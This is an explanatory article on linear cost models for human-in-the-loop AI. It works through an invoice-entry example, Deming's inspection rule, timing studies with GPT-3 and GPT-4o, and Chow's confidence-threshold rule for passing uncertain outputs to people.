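# Cost models for human-in-the-loop AI: the costs of solving, inspecting and missing errors

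## The unit costs and the linear model

In human-in-the-loop AI, an AI model and a person share work. The model drafts, classifies or extracts something, and the person decides what to do with the result. Lawyers work this way when software ranks documents for them, and so do radiologists who read scans alongside an image classifier. The person's time and any missed mistakes both cost money, so whoever sets up the work has to decide how much of the model's output a person should look at. A cost model helps with this decision by estimating what each option would cost. The simplest kind, a linear cost function, multiplies the number of items in each category by a fixed unit cost and adds up the results.

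A clerk enters suppliers' invoices into a firm's accounts. Each invoice is one item, the unit of work. Typing in an invoice from scratch takes ten minutes, which is the solving cost, S. The firm then buys a language model that reads the scanned invoice and fills in the fields. Comparing those fields with the scan takes the clerk two minutes, which is the inspection cost, V. (Much of the literature uses "validation" or "verification" for inspection.) If the clerk finds a mistake, the time needed to correct it is the repair cost, R. The clerk can discard the output and start over, so R is at most S, and many cost models set the two equal. If nobody catches the mistake, the firm makes a wrong payment, and someone spends an hour sorting it out with the supplier. That hour is the undetected-error loss, E.

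The cost model uses two probabilities along with these four costs. The error rate, p, is the probability that the AI's output for an item is wrong. The detection rate, d, is the probability that inspection catches a wrong output.

Suppose the model gets nine invoices in ten right. Whether the clerk should check them also depends on how long checking and repairs take, how much time a missed error wastes, and how many errors the clerk notices. If a missed error wastes an hour, accepting everything loses an average of six minutes per invoice. Checking everything takes two minutes per invoice plus a ten-minute repair on every tenth one, an average of three minutes, so checking is worthwhile. If the model instead fills in an internal cost code with the same accuracy, and a mistake wastes only twelve minutes, accepting everything loses 1.2 minutes per invoice and checking is not worthwhile. If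 a wrong payment wastes ten hours and the clerk notices only half of the errors, the average is 32.5 minutes per invoice with checking, including time lost to missed errors, and 60 minutes without it. The firm would then do better to switch the model off and have the clerk type the entries.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, applied this point to model training. They assumed a person who either accepts a recommendation or solves the task at a cost in effort, and they trained classifiers to maximise the expected utility of the pair instead of accuracy. On hospital records for predicting deaths, a linear classifier trained this way was 0.4 percentage points less accurate but raised expected utility from 0.694 to 0.760. However, the utility computed from the actual right and wrong answers fell from 0.800 to 0.765, so the result is weaker than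 it looks. An exhaustive search on simplified data found classifiers that beat the standard one on actual outcomes in four of six data sets, mostly by small margins. The most accurate classifier is therefore not always the most useful, but training directly for usefulness is harder than the argument suggests. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (2026) extends the argument to whole sessions with language-model agents and judges them by the quality of the outcome relative to the effort of prompting, reading and repairing.

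### Three policies

A table can give each policy's expected cost per item in terms of the four costs and two probabilities.

| Policy | Expected cost per item |
|---|---|
| Solve by hand | S |
| Accept unchecked | pE |
| Inspect everything | V + pdR + p(1 − d)E |

In the last row, the clerk pays V on every item because nobody can tell beforehand which outputs contain mistakes. A fraction p of the outputs are wrong. Inspection catches a share d of these, which cost R each, and misses the remaining 1 − d, which cost E each.

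Published models differ mainly in which terms they include. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) counts a worker's costs of running the AI, verifying its output, and redoing the whole task whenever verification finds an error, so R equals S. Its cost formula covers the worker's effort and has no term for E. *A general supply-inspect cost framework to regulate the reliability-usability trade-offs* (Martínez-Plumed, Jaimovitch-López and colleagues, 2024) assigns separate costs to the examples a person solves for the model and the outputs a person inspects.

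The table assumes that people who solve an item by hand always get it right, that running the model is free, and that an inspector never flags a correct output as wrong (a false alarm). None of these assumptions is true, but they are tolerable for a first pass because each is easy to remove once the thresholds are established.

### When inspection pays

Start with the choice between accepting and inspecting. Errors that inspection misses cost the same under both policies, so they drop out of the comparison. What remains is the cost of looking plus the cost of repairs, V + pdR, against the loss that inspection prevents, pdE. Inspection is cheaper when

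V < pd(E − R).

The product pd is the chance that inspecting an item turns up an error, and E − R is the saving when it does. Solving the condition for the error rate gives p > V/[d(E − R)].

Inspection also has to cost less than solving by hand, which requires V + p[dR + (1 − d)E] < S, or p < (S − V)/[dR + (1 − d)E]. Inspection is the cheapest of the three policies when the error rate is between this threshold and the previous one. At lower error rates it is cheaper to trust the model without checking, and at higher rates inspection costs more than solving by hand.

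Both limits become simpler if inspection is perfect (d = 1) and a repair is a full redo (R = S). Inspection is then cheapest when p lies between V/(E − S) and 1 − V/S. The upper limit no longer depends on E because a perfect inspector misses no errors.

The band can also be empty. Inspection compares best with the alternatives at p = S/E, where acceptance and solving by hand cost the same. As the error rate falls below that point, acceptance gets cheaper faster than inspection does, and as it rises above that point, inspection gets more expensive while the cost of solving by hand stays constant. At p = S/E, inspection costs V + S²/E and either alternative costs S. So if V exceeds S(E − S)/E, inspection is never the cheapest policy at any error rate. With imperfect detection, the limit on V falls to d times that amount.

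For the invoices, S = R = 10, V = 2 and E = 60 minutes. If the clerk catches every error (d = 1), the band of error rates where inspection is worthwhile runs from 2/50, or 4%, to 1 − 2/10, or 80%. Inspection would still be worthwhile at some error rates if it took up to 8.3 minutes per invoice. If the clerk catches only half of the errors, the lower limit doubles to 8% and the upper limit drops to 8/35, about 23%. The upper limit falls so far because each missed error takes 60 minutes, compared with 10 for a caught one. If d is below 24%, inspection isn't worthwhile at any error rate.

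| Error rate | Solve by hand | Accept | Inspect, d = 1 | Inspect, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 10 | 6 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 20% | 10 | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| 30% | 10 | 18 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 54 | 11 | 33.5 |

*Minutes per invoice.*

In the 30% row, which is the most worrying, a firm that assumes perfect checking will inspect everything and budget five minutes per invoice. If its clerk catches only half of the errors, each invoice will actually take 12.5 minutes on average, more than the firm spent before it had a model. Another department may spend much of that time later, so the firm may not notice.

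An inspection cost of two minutes is also optimistic for some kinds of work. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), an account of a mathematical counterexample found with the help of language models, reports that reviewing the argument and its certificate took longer than producing them with the models. V can therefore be the largest part of the total cost, although it may still have been below S, since finding the counterexample without any model might have taken far longer. *NOVA* (2026) lets verification effort grow as the length of the output raised to a power of one or more. If that power were 1.5, an output twice as long would take 2.8 times as long to check. The band would then narrow as tasks got longer, if the time to do the work by hand grew only in proportion to length. The exponent is assumed rather than measured, so this possibility needs testing.

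### Relaxing the simplifications

Let h be the rate at which people make mistakes when solving by hand. Solving by hand then costs S + hE, so accepting costs less whenever p is below S/E + h. Bansal and colleagues derive the same condition but state it as the minimum confidence at which a person should accept a single recommendation. If h is 5%, the threshold for p rises from 16.7% to 21.7%. If repairs go wrong at the same rate, the inspection band for a perfectly attentive clerk hardly changes, running from 4.3% to about 85%. Human error of this size makes the model look slightly better but doesn't change the overall results much.

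Running the model adds a cost of M per item whether its answer is accepted or inspected, so M affects only the comparison with hand-solving. If M is worth one minute, the upper limit of the band falls from 80% to 70%. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) includes not only the cost of each use but also data annotation over the model's lifetime, computing for training, and the fixed expense of implementation and maintenance. A fixed cost adds little per item when spread over many items, but it can change which option is cheapest when spread over few. A set-up worth 100 hours adds one minute per invoice for a firm with 6,000 invoices. For a firm with 600, it adds ten minutes per invoice, and typing them in by hand is cheapest even if the model never errs.

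*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating a task is falling towards zero while the cost of verifying the result is rising, because feedback is slow and experts are scarce, and that unverified output will therefore be widely used. In the linear model, cheaper automation alone cannot cause this, since M adds equally to the costs of accepting and inspecting, but more expensive verification can. Once V passes its ceiling, the choice is only between solving by hand and accepting. The border between those two is (S − M)/E, so a fall in M then favours acceptance.

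False alarms add to the cost of inspection. If an inspector redoes a share f of the correct outputs, the extra cost is (1 − p)fR per item. With f at 5% and d = 1, the inspection band for the invoices shrinks only a little, to between 5% and 79%. But f and d rise together. A clerk who redoes every invoice that looks faintly odd will catch more errors and also waste more time on good invoices. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) therefore combines the two rates into a single index from signal detection theory, which converts each rate to a z-score and subtracts the false-alarm score from the detection score. In its worked example, an organisation with 5% false alarms detects 50% of errors unaided and 91.1% with the help of a checker. Applied to the invoices, those rates give an inspection band of about 10% to 22% unaided and about 5% to 54% with the checker. Where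 natural errors are too rare to measure detection, the paper recommends planting known errors among the cases. In a test with 100 wrong and 100 clean cases, the index has a standard error of about 0.25, which is small enough to distinguish inspection with and without the checker, since their scores differ by about 1.3.

The formulas also treat V and d as independent, but a clerk who looks longer finds more errors. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a worker who spends time t reviewing and correcting a wrong output gets it right with probability 1 − e^(−t), so the first minutes of review are the most productive. Suppose that for the clerk one unit of t is two minutes, including any repair. The review time that minimizes cost is then zero below an error rate of about 3.3%, 2.2 minutes at 10%, and 3.6 minutes at 20%. Above that threshold, each doubling of the error rate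 adds 1.4 minutes, so on this view it makes sense to review each item somewhat longer when the model is worse.

A stronger check, like a first check, is worthwhile only if it saves more than it adds in cost. If a second look would raise the clerk's detection rate from one half to one, it is worth up to 25p minutes per invoice, or 2.5 minutes at an error rate of 10%. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar rule for chains of language-model agents that pass work to one another. The added cost of the next level of checking must not exceed the loss from a failure times the number of extra failures it prevents. But that rule holds only for a given rate of corrupted input, and in a chain each step inherits the errors that the previous one missed. Suppose fresh failures occur at 5% of steps. By the paper's formula, the share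 of corrupted outputs settles at 9.5% if checks stop half of the inherited errors and at 5.5% if they stop nine-tenths. Because better checking lowers p, a designer has to compare the total costs of the two arrangements, using a separate value of p for each.

### What linearity implies

Multiplying all the costs by the same number doesn't change any comparison, so only the ratios between costs matter. For a clerk who costs $30 an hour, the invoice example becomes $5 to solve or repair, $1 to inspect and $30 for a missed error, and the band still runs from 4% to 80%. A designer who doesn't know the wage bill can therefore still find the right policy from ratios, such as a missed error costing about six times as much as doing the item by hand. But if E is a fine or a lost customer rather than somebody's time, a rise in wages changes the ratios and makes inspection less attractive.

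A second consequence is that, when all the items in a batch have the same error rate, inspecting only some of them never costs less than the better of inspecting all and inspecting none. If a firm inspects a share x of the batch and accepts the rest, its cost per item is x times the cost of inspection plus (1 − x) times the cost of acceptance. This is a straight line in x, so it is lowest at one of its ends. At an error rate of 10% and with perfect detection, inspecting 40% of the invoices costs 4.8 minutes per invoice, compared with six minutes for inspecting none and three for inspecting all. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) uses the same reasoning for a system that can accept an answer, reject it, or send it to a more expensive check. Choosing at random among these actions yields an average of their costs, which is never below the lowest of them.

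This conclusion assumes that items are alike and independent, and that costs add up item by item. It can fail when inspecting one item gives information about others. If a scanner fault garbles a whole morning's invoices, the first few checks will reveal it, and the clerk can then decide about the rest. Inspecting a few items first is better here than either extreme. The conclusion can also fail when costs do not add up in this way, for instance when the hundredth check of the day takes a tired clerk longer than the first.

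All-or-nothing policies also change abruptly with the error rate. At an error rate of 3% the clerk should check no invoices, and at 5% all of them. For a firm with 1,000 invoices a week, that is the difference between no checking and 33 hours of it, close to a full-time job. But the two policies have nearly the same total cost near the threshold, so choosing the wrong one at either 3% or 5% wastes only half a minute per invoice. A small error in p near the threshold therefore adds little to the total cost but can greatly change the staffing the firm needs.

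The change can be just as abrupt when a cost changes and the error rate does not. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) describes a policy that assigns each chest X-ray to an AI model, to a radiologist, or to a radiologist who sees the model's output. With human work priced at zero, 78.5% of the 65 test images for abnormalities of the heart and central chest involved a radiologist. At a price of 0.02, measured on the scale of the diagnostic score, the share was 1.5%. For airspace opacity, a clouding of the lungs, it fell more gradually, from 94% to 54%, and then to 8% at a price of 0.05. At 0.10 every image went to the model alone. Each image switches at its own price, and the decline for airspace opacity was presumably gradual because those prices were spread out. With 65 images per finding, the percentages are rough, but a fall from 78.5% to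 1.5% is too large to be due to chance in the sample.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

W. Edwards Deming analysed the same problem in manufacturing in *Fuera de crisis*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*. A manufacturer buys parts from a supplier, and a fraction p of them are defective. Inspecting a part costs k₁. If a defective part gets into production, the finished assembly fails its test, and taking it apart, repairing it and retesting it costs k₂. In either case, finding a good replacement part costs k. The average cost per part is therefore k₁ + pk if the manufacturer inspects every part and p(k₂ + k) if it inspects none. These are equal when p = k₁/k₂, so the manufacturer should inspect every part if the defect rate is above k₁/k₂ and none if it is below.

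This is the lower limit of the inspection band in different notation. If V = k₁, R = k and E = k₂ + k, then V/(E − R) equals k₁/k₂ when detection is perfect. The example has no upper limit because the manufacturer cannot make the parts by hand.

In one of Deming's examples, a television manufacturer tested every incoming integrated circuit at 30 cents each. Replacing a bad circuit once it was inside a set cost 100 times as much, so the break-even defect rate was 1%. The actual rate was about 0.015%, so the testing wasted nearly 30 cents per circuit. At 60 circuits per set, the waste came to close to a tenth of the manufacturing cost. By contrast, checking a transaction at a bank cost 25 cents and correcting an error later cost $500, so the break-even error rate was one in 2,000. Errors occurred once in 1,000 transactions, so under the rule, the bank should check all of them.

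The bank's case is less clear-cut if the checker misses errors. Deming adds that a checker of such work may find only half of them, or two-thirds at best. If the checker finds a fraction d of the errors, the break-even error rate is k₁/(dk₂). With d at one half, this is one in 1,000, the same as the bank's error rate, so checking everything and checking nothing would cost the same. Deming recommends instead that two people do the work separately and a machine compare their results.

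SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) teaches the rule with a pack of cards in which clubs are the defects, so the defect rate is always 25%. If inspecting a card costs $1 and missing a defect costs $10, the break-even rate is 10%, so the players should inspect every card. If the costs are $2 and $5, the break-even rate is 40%, so they should inspect none.

The usual objection to the rule is that it assumes a stable, known defect rate. Deming said explicitly that manufacturers who do not know their defect rate should not skip inspection, and that they need records showing that incoming lots fall reliably on one side of the break-even point. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, had already insisted that factories are not naturally in a state of statistical control, in which a process varies only at random around a steady level, and have to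 achieve it. Where quality swings unpredictably across the break-even point, he calls the situation a state of chaos and suggests either full inspection or a simple sampling rule by Joyce Orsini. When k₂ is between 10 and 1,000 times k₁, her rule is to test 200 items and screen the whole remainder if even one is defective. The invoices, with a ratio of 25, would fall within this range.

NIST, the American standards institute, describes this kind of sampling as the middle of the road between full inspection and none. In a stable process, the sample carries no information about the items left in the lot, but sampling is still needed to check whether the process remains stable. This check matters at least as much for AI models as for circuits, because an update to the model or a new supplier with an unfamiliar invoice layout can change p from one day to the next.

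The loss from a passed defect is no easier to estimate. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, finds no fault with the rule's logic but says that damage to a company's reputation dominates this cost and is hard to quantify. Deming likewise wrote that nobody can put a dollar value on an unhappy customer. This uncertainty affects the threshold directly. If a wrong invoice really costs 30 minutes instead of the assumed 60, the clerk should start checking at an error rate of 10%, and if it costs 120, at 1.8%.

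Even a stable error rate takes many checks to measure precisely. Suppose the clerk checks 200 invoices and finds eight errors. The best estimate of p is 4%, which is right at the threshold, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 2% to 8%. Narrowing that to within one percentage point takes about 1,500 checked invoices. Deming remarked that the difficulty would disappear if every lot came with a label stating its defect rate, since the buyer could then apply the rule lot by lot. Many AI models attach a similar label, a confidence score, to each output. The score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that outputs with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

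Checking calibration is harder than estimating an average. According to *The Verification Tax* (2026), the uncertainty in a measured calibration error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of labelled examples, so halving it takes eight times as many. As models improve, the uncertainty also shrinks more slowly than the error rate, so it grows relative to the errors that remain. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the lowest achievable uncertainty is between 1.6 and 1.8 percentage points. If an auditor can choose which inputs to test, the uncertainty shrinks faster, with the square root of the number of labels. Substitutes for labels, such as asking a second language model to judge the first, do not help in the worst case. People therefore have to check many outputs against the truth before they can know that it is safe to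 stop checking.

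## Everyday tasks with GPT-3: timing every human step

In the invoice example, the software read each scan by itself, so the clerk had nothing to do until the model's answer arrived. People who use a general-purpose language model first have to work out how to ask for what they want, and then find the answer in the output. *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?* (Moreno Casares, Loe and colleagues, 2022) presents a cost model that includes this work, and reports how long volunteers took to do each part of it with GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI.

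### Two cost formulas

Someone working alone spends time G on an item, which is the solving cost, S, under another name. The answer may not be very good, so there is also a loss, L, which runs from 0 for a fully useful answer to 1 for a useless one. With a weight β that converts time into loss, n items cost

Cₕ(n) = n(Lₕ + βG).

With a model, the person first devises a way to phrase the request and read the reply, at a cost D. This happens once for each kind of task. For every item, the person then wraps the details in the prompt (W), extracts the answer from the reply (U, for "unwrapping") and validates it, which means checking that it makes sense and is useful (V). The total is

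Cₕₘ(n) = αD + n[Lₘ + γ(W + U) + δV].

Each letter in these simplified formulas stands for an average. The full formulas sum over the possible items, the prompts people might write and the possible answers, weighting each by its probability.

For addition, a person might devise the pattern "The sum of … and … is:" and wrap 13 and 2 in it. If the reply is "15", extraction takes no effort. The reply "15, and the sum of 13 and 2 is 17" is correct up to the comma but then contradicts itself, so the person has to decide where to stop reading. The reply "A number" is true and easy to extract, but the person should find during validation that it is useless.

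The Greek letters are weights that put seconds and loss on one scale. If a useless answer does as much harm as 200 wasted seconds, each second has a weight of 1/200, and a difference of 0.3 in loss is equivalent to 60 seconds. With separate weights, a second spent devising a prompt can count for more than one spent reading. Any such weight is a judgement, however, and Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, prefers to leave it open and report the value at which the decision changes. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it is worth using as long as each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later.

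The number of items matters because the person pays D only once. If all four weights equal b, the model is cheaper when

n > D / [G − W − U − V − (Lₘ − Lₕ)/b],

provided that the expression in brackets is positive. If it is zero or negative, the model is never worthwhile, however many items there are. Suppose a shop assistant needs 40 seconds to work out a discounted price by hand. With a model, wrapping, extracting and validating take 30 seconds, and devising the prompt took a minute. The assistant saves ten seconds per price and comes out ahead from the seventh price onwards. But if the model's answers have a loss just 0.05 higher, and a useless answer costs 200 seconds, the saving disappears. Putting solved examples in the prompt might reduce the loss, but solving them would add to D.

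The formula omits the detection rate and repair cost used in the first section. Validation takes time but has no effect on Lₘ, so a person who finds that an answer is useless still bears the full loss. Taken literally, the formula implies that validation is never worthwhile. In practice, people check answers so that they can redo the bad ones. Lijo's cost model includes both detection and repair, along with the time spent specifying the task and waiting for the reply.

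### The questionnaires

Moreno Casares and colleagues recruited volunteers through social networks and internet forums and divided them at random. A group of 36 used GPT-3 and a group of 34 worked alone. Both groups had four tasks:

- working out prices after discounts
- writing an email to tell a customer how an investment had turned out, which was often bad news
- proposing a recipe from a list of ingredients and utensils
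- writing song lyrics about animals for a two-year-old

Each task had three items of different difficulty, so the GPT-3 group wrote 432 prompts. The whole study took about 52 hours of human work.

The GPT-3 group wrote their prompts in a first questionnaire. The researchers took the time for the first prompt in each task as D + W and the time for the second and third as W alone. They then ran the prompts through GPT-3, sent each volunteer the replies in a second questionnaire, and timed how long the volunteer took to find the answer (U) and to rate its usefulness from 1 to 5 (V). They converted the ratings to losses in steps of 0.25, from 0 for a rating of 5 to 1 for a rating of 1. The other group solved the same items and rated their own answers. The researchers used mean losses but median times, because some volunteers took breaks despite instructions not to.

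| Task | Time with GPT-3, compared with working alone | Mean loss with GPT-3 | Mean loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | Longer | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Email | Longer | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Recipes | Longer | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Song lyrics | No significant difference | 0.47 | 0.47 |

On the first three tasks, people spent longer with GPT-3 and rated their answers no better than when they worked alone. Working alone was therefore better no matter how heavily useless answers are penalized, so the comparison didn't require values for the weights in the formulas. The two approaches tied only on lyrics. Lyrics are easy to request and judge but slow to write, so one would expect a model to help most there.

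The recipes scored equally, but people were rating different things. Those who worked alone usually just named a dish, while GPT-3 often wrote out a whole recipe but used ingredients that were not on the list. For the email, some of the loss of 0.59 is due to the volunteers' prompts. They took by far the longest to devise a prompt for this task, and a third of the prompts still left out information that the model needed, compared with at most 14% in the other tasks.

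A member of the research team also scored GPT-3's answers. The average loss on the discounts was 0.71 even for the easiest items, which Moreno Casares and colleagues take as a sign that the model did not understand the request. But by their own reasoning, failure on very easy items can also mean that a model lacks the ability altogether, and the scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

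### What the timings measured

The published comparison counts all of D against a single item, so it applies to somebody who does each task once. A person with fifty similar emails to write would spread D over all of them. The email task had the largest D, so repetition would help it most, although the answers would still be worse. The size of the effect also depends on the use of medians where the formulas call for averages. A few very slow items raise the average without moving the median. Using medians is a sensible way to limit the effect of volunteers who leave mid-task, but it also discounts items that really did take a long time.

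The volunteers wrote all their prompts before they saw any of GPT-3's replies, so they could not rephrase a request that had failed or learn from the first item how to word the second. This probably made the model look worse than it would have in ordinary use. The ratings probably did too, because people tend to judge their own work generously.

The measure of validation is the weakest part of the study, and it probably favours GPT-3. Choosing a number from 1 to 5 can take a few seconds, whereas checking a discount means doing the sum again. A proper check would have taken longer, so this flaw doesn't undermine the finding that GPT-3 made three tasks slower. However, the study did not measure whether people caught errors, so it gives no value for the detection rate, d. We also can't estimate d by comparing the volunteers' ratings with the researcher's scores, because the volunteers rated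 usefulness. They could give a correct answer about a two-for-one offer a low mark because they hadn't needed help with it.

### Timings with newer models

These results describe a model that is now obsolete, and Moreno Casares and colleagues expected the results to change as models improved and people learned to use them. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, made a similar comparison with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They randomly assigned about 1,000 people to do tasks alone or with the model. There were 24 tasks, in easy and difficult versions, and a person could finish each one alone in under five minutes.

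With GPT-4o, people took 86.2 seconds on average, spending 48.7 on prompting and 37.6 on reading the reply. Without it they took 93.7 seconds, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model made six tasks faster, including writing a five-sentence product review (by 89 seconds) and adding seven numbers (by 31 seconds). It made five slower, including naming an Olympic medallist (by about 31 seconds). On the easy versions overall, people took 70.2 seconds with the model and 60.2 without it. Better models would help little here, because typing or pasting a question such as 27 + 56 already takes longer than answering it.

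Answers were better with GPT-3, at least by a rough measure. The researchers discarded 4.7% of the answers from people working alone as wrong or poor, but only 2.3% from people using the model. If the same gap held for the easy tasks, using the model would be worth the ten extra seconds whenever a bad answer wasted more than about seven minutes.

People in a separate sample, asked to predict these times, expected the model to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5. Their forecasts for working alone were about right, but they underestimated how long the task would take with the model. A firm that asks its staff to estimate the costs in these formulas is likely to make the same mistake.

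Reading can take longer than prompting when replies are wordy. In a companion study, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), people given a logic problem spent 114 seconds longer reading GPT-4o's reply than writing the prompt, and took almost two minutes longer than people who solved it alone. Writers in *Reactive Writers* (2026) wrote nothing during the nearly two minutes per essay that an AI model's suggestions were on their screens, and they saved only 7.5% to 10% of their time. One person interviewed for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) gave up using language models to find research papers because sifting out the invented ones took at least as long as searching without a model.

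For longer work, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) labelled screen recordings of software developers in steps of about ten seconds. When the developers could use AI, they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. Their tasks took 19% longer than without it, although they believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster. METR (2026), the research organisation behind the study, repeated the experiment with later tools and estimated that tasks took ten of the original developers 18% less time with AI. The margin of error ran from 38% less to 9% more, and many developers withheld tasks that they did not want to do without AI, so the true gain may be larger. Some also worked on something else while their AI agents ran and found it hard to say how long each task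 had taken, which is a problem for any cost model that assigns a person's time to one item at a time.

Unlike the timings above, those in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) come with a measure of how many errors people caught. In the study, 180 people received prepared answers to everyday requests, such as choosing a smart lock and having it fitted within a week. Two of every three answers broke a stated requirement, for instance by allowing two weeks for the fitting. People spent 81 seconds reading an answer and 81 seconds deciding what to change, and they named the planted error in 38% of the faulty answers. In a second group, the assistant first asked two questions about the user's preferences. This group spent 55 seconds reading and 60 seconds deciding, and named the error in 30% of cases. The difference in errors named could be due to chance, but the second group also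 accepted more faulty answers unchanged, 52% compared with 39%.

With a detection rate of 38% and the clerk's costs from the invoice example, inspection would be the cheapest policy only at error rates between about 11% and 20%, instead of between 4% and 80%. The participants' bonus did not depend on finding errors, so a clerk who has to answer for wrong payments might do better. But the planted errors were fairly easy to find, because the requirements stayed on the screen. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified an error of this kind, and only one identified a factual error that required looking at a source.

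The two groups also give a rough idea of how detection depends on time. Lijo uses the same kind of curve as *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error. If readers find 38% of errors in 81 seconds, κ is about 170 seconds, and they should find 28% in 55 seconds, close to the observed 30%. Two averages cannot confirm the shape of the curve, but if it is roughly right, a reader would have to spend more than six minutes on a 200-word answer to catch 90% of errors. For many everyday requests, that is longer than doing the task by hand.

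## Passing uncertain answers to a person

A reader who needs six minutes to check a 200-word answer properly can't check every answer that carefully, so it helps to know which ones are likely to be wrong. The batch thresholds in the first section used the same error rate for every item. With a model's confidence scores, a firm can instead decide for each item whether to pass it to a person. The basic rule dates from the 1950s, when engineers were building machines to read printed characters.

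### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, studied machines that read numbers printed in magnetic ink on cheques. When worn print or electrical noise made a character ambiguous, the machine had to guess or reject it. Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints Chow's two main papers on the problem. The first, *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957), assigns a cost to each correct reading, rejection and error, and finds the rule with the lowest expected cost. Errors usually cost far more than rejections because nobody notices them. Some errors can also cost more than others, since reading a four as a nine may do more harm than reading it as an asterisk.

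If all errors cost the same, and likewise all rejections and all correct readings, the rule reduces to one threshold. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gives it as

t = (cost of rejection − cost of correct reading) / (cost of error − cost of correct reading).

The machine should reject a character whenever the probability that its best guess is wrong exceeds t. A rejected character goes to a second scan or to a person.

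For the invoices, a correct entry costs nothing further, a rejection costs S because the clerk types the invoice, and an error costs E. The threshold for the error probability is therefore S/E, the same ratio that separates accepting from hand-solving a whole batch, but applied here to each invoice. With S = 10 and E = 60 minutes, the threshold is 16.7%, so the clerk types every invoice for which the model's confidence is below 83.3%. The cost of running the model does not affect the threshold because the firm has already paid it when the score becomes available.

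Chow also showed that the threshold determines how many rejections it takes to remove one more error. At a threshold of one in six, the next six rejections remove one error on average, and the other five answers would have been right. Each further error takes more rejections to remove. A firm can also estimate its error rate from the scores alone. If 4% of all invoices have an error probability of about 10%, accepting them adds 0.4 percentage points to the error rate, and adding up all such accepted groups gives the total. Chow valued this because people must inspect a large sample to find real errors, whereas a machine can count its own rejections. However, the estimate will be unreliable if the error probabilities are inaccurate.

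### Accept, inspect or solve by hand

The inspection band from the first section can give Chow's rule the middle option it lacks. A clerk who catches every error should leave an invoice alone if its error probability is below 4%, type it from scratch if it is above 80%, and inspect it otherwise.

| Model's confidence | Error probability | Accept | Inspect | Solve by hand | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
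| 99% | 1% | 0.6 | 2.1 | 10 | Accept |
| 97% | 3% | 1.8 | 2.3 | 10 | Accept |
| 90% | 10% | 6 | 3 | 10 | Inspect |
| 50% | 50% | 30 | 7 | 10 | Inspect |
| 10% | 90% | 54 | 11 | 10 | Solve by hand |

*Expected minutes for each of five invoices.*

Choosing the option that takes the least time for each invoice brings the total to 22.4 minutes. Inspecting all five, the best single policy for the batch, takes 25.4 minutes, and Chow's rule without inspection takes 28.4. Choosing separately for each invoice therefore saves three minutes over inspecting them all, and two of those minutes come from the invoices that the clerk no longer opens.

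If the clerk catches only half of the errors, the inspection zone shrinks to between 8% and 23%. The invoice with 50% confidence then goes to hand-typing, and the total rises to 27.9 minutes, only slightly less than without inspection. When checking is unreliable, it is usually better to have a person do doubtful items by hand than to check the model's answers.

Sorting also depends on how much the scores vary. If a model gives 90% confidence to every invoice and gets nine in ten right, its scores are perfectly calibrated, but the clerk can't use them to choose which invoices to open. Useful scores have to be accurate as probabilities and also differ between right and wrong answers.

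### What overconfidence costs

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when the probability estimates contain errors, a single threshold does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A firm could similarly set a separate threshold for each supplier.

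*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) needs less accurate probabilities, because the decision depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls. If the rule requires 80% confidence, the decision is the same whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. The same is true of the three zones. If an invoice has a score of 70% but a true probability of 50%, the clerk inspects it either way, so the error adds no cost. Poor calibration adds cost only when it moves an item into the wrong zone.

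Overconfidence often does exactly that. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites tests by Sun and colleagues in which every language model was overconfident, by 20 to 60 percentage points. With a gap of 20 points, only 78% of invoices scored at 98% would be right. The clerk would accept them, losing an average of 13.2 minutes on each, when inspecting them would have taken 4.2. That wastes nine minutes per invoice, or 15 hours per hundred invoices. If the model were underconfident by 20 points, invoices scored at 78% would be right 98% of the time. The clerk would inspect them for 2.2 minutes each when accepting them would have lost an average of 1.2, which wastes only one minute per invoice. A firm that doubts its model's calibration should therefore require a higher confidence score before accepting an answer unchecked.

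In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models' overconfidence differed between sets of questions, and their stated confidence changed too little as questions got harder. A correction that works for one supplier's invoices may therefore fail for another's. Models also often round their confidence. Chat models without a reasoning stage gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did so in 61.1%. The invoices need 96% confidence to go through unchecked, so a model that rounds to the nearest 5% can reach that only by giving 100%.

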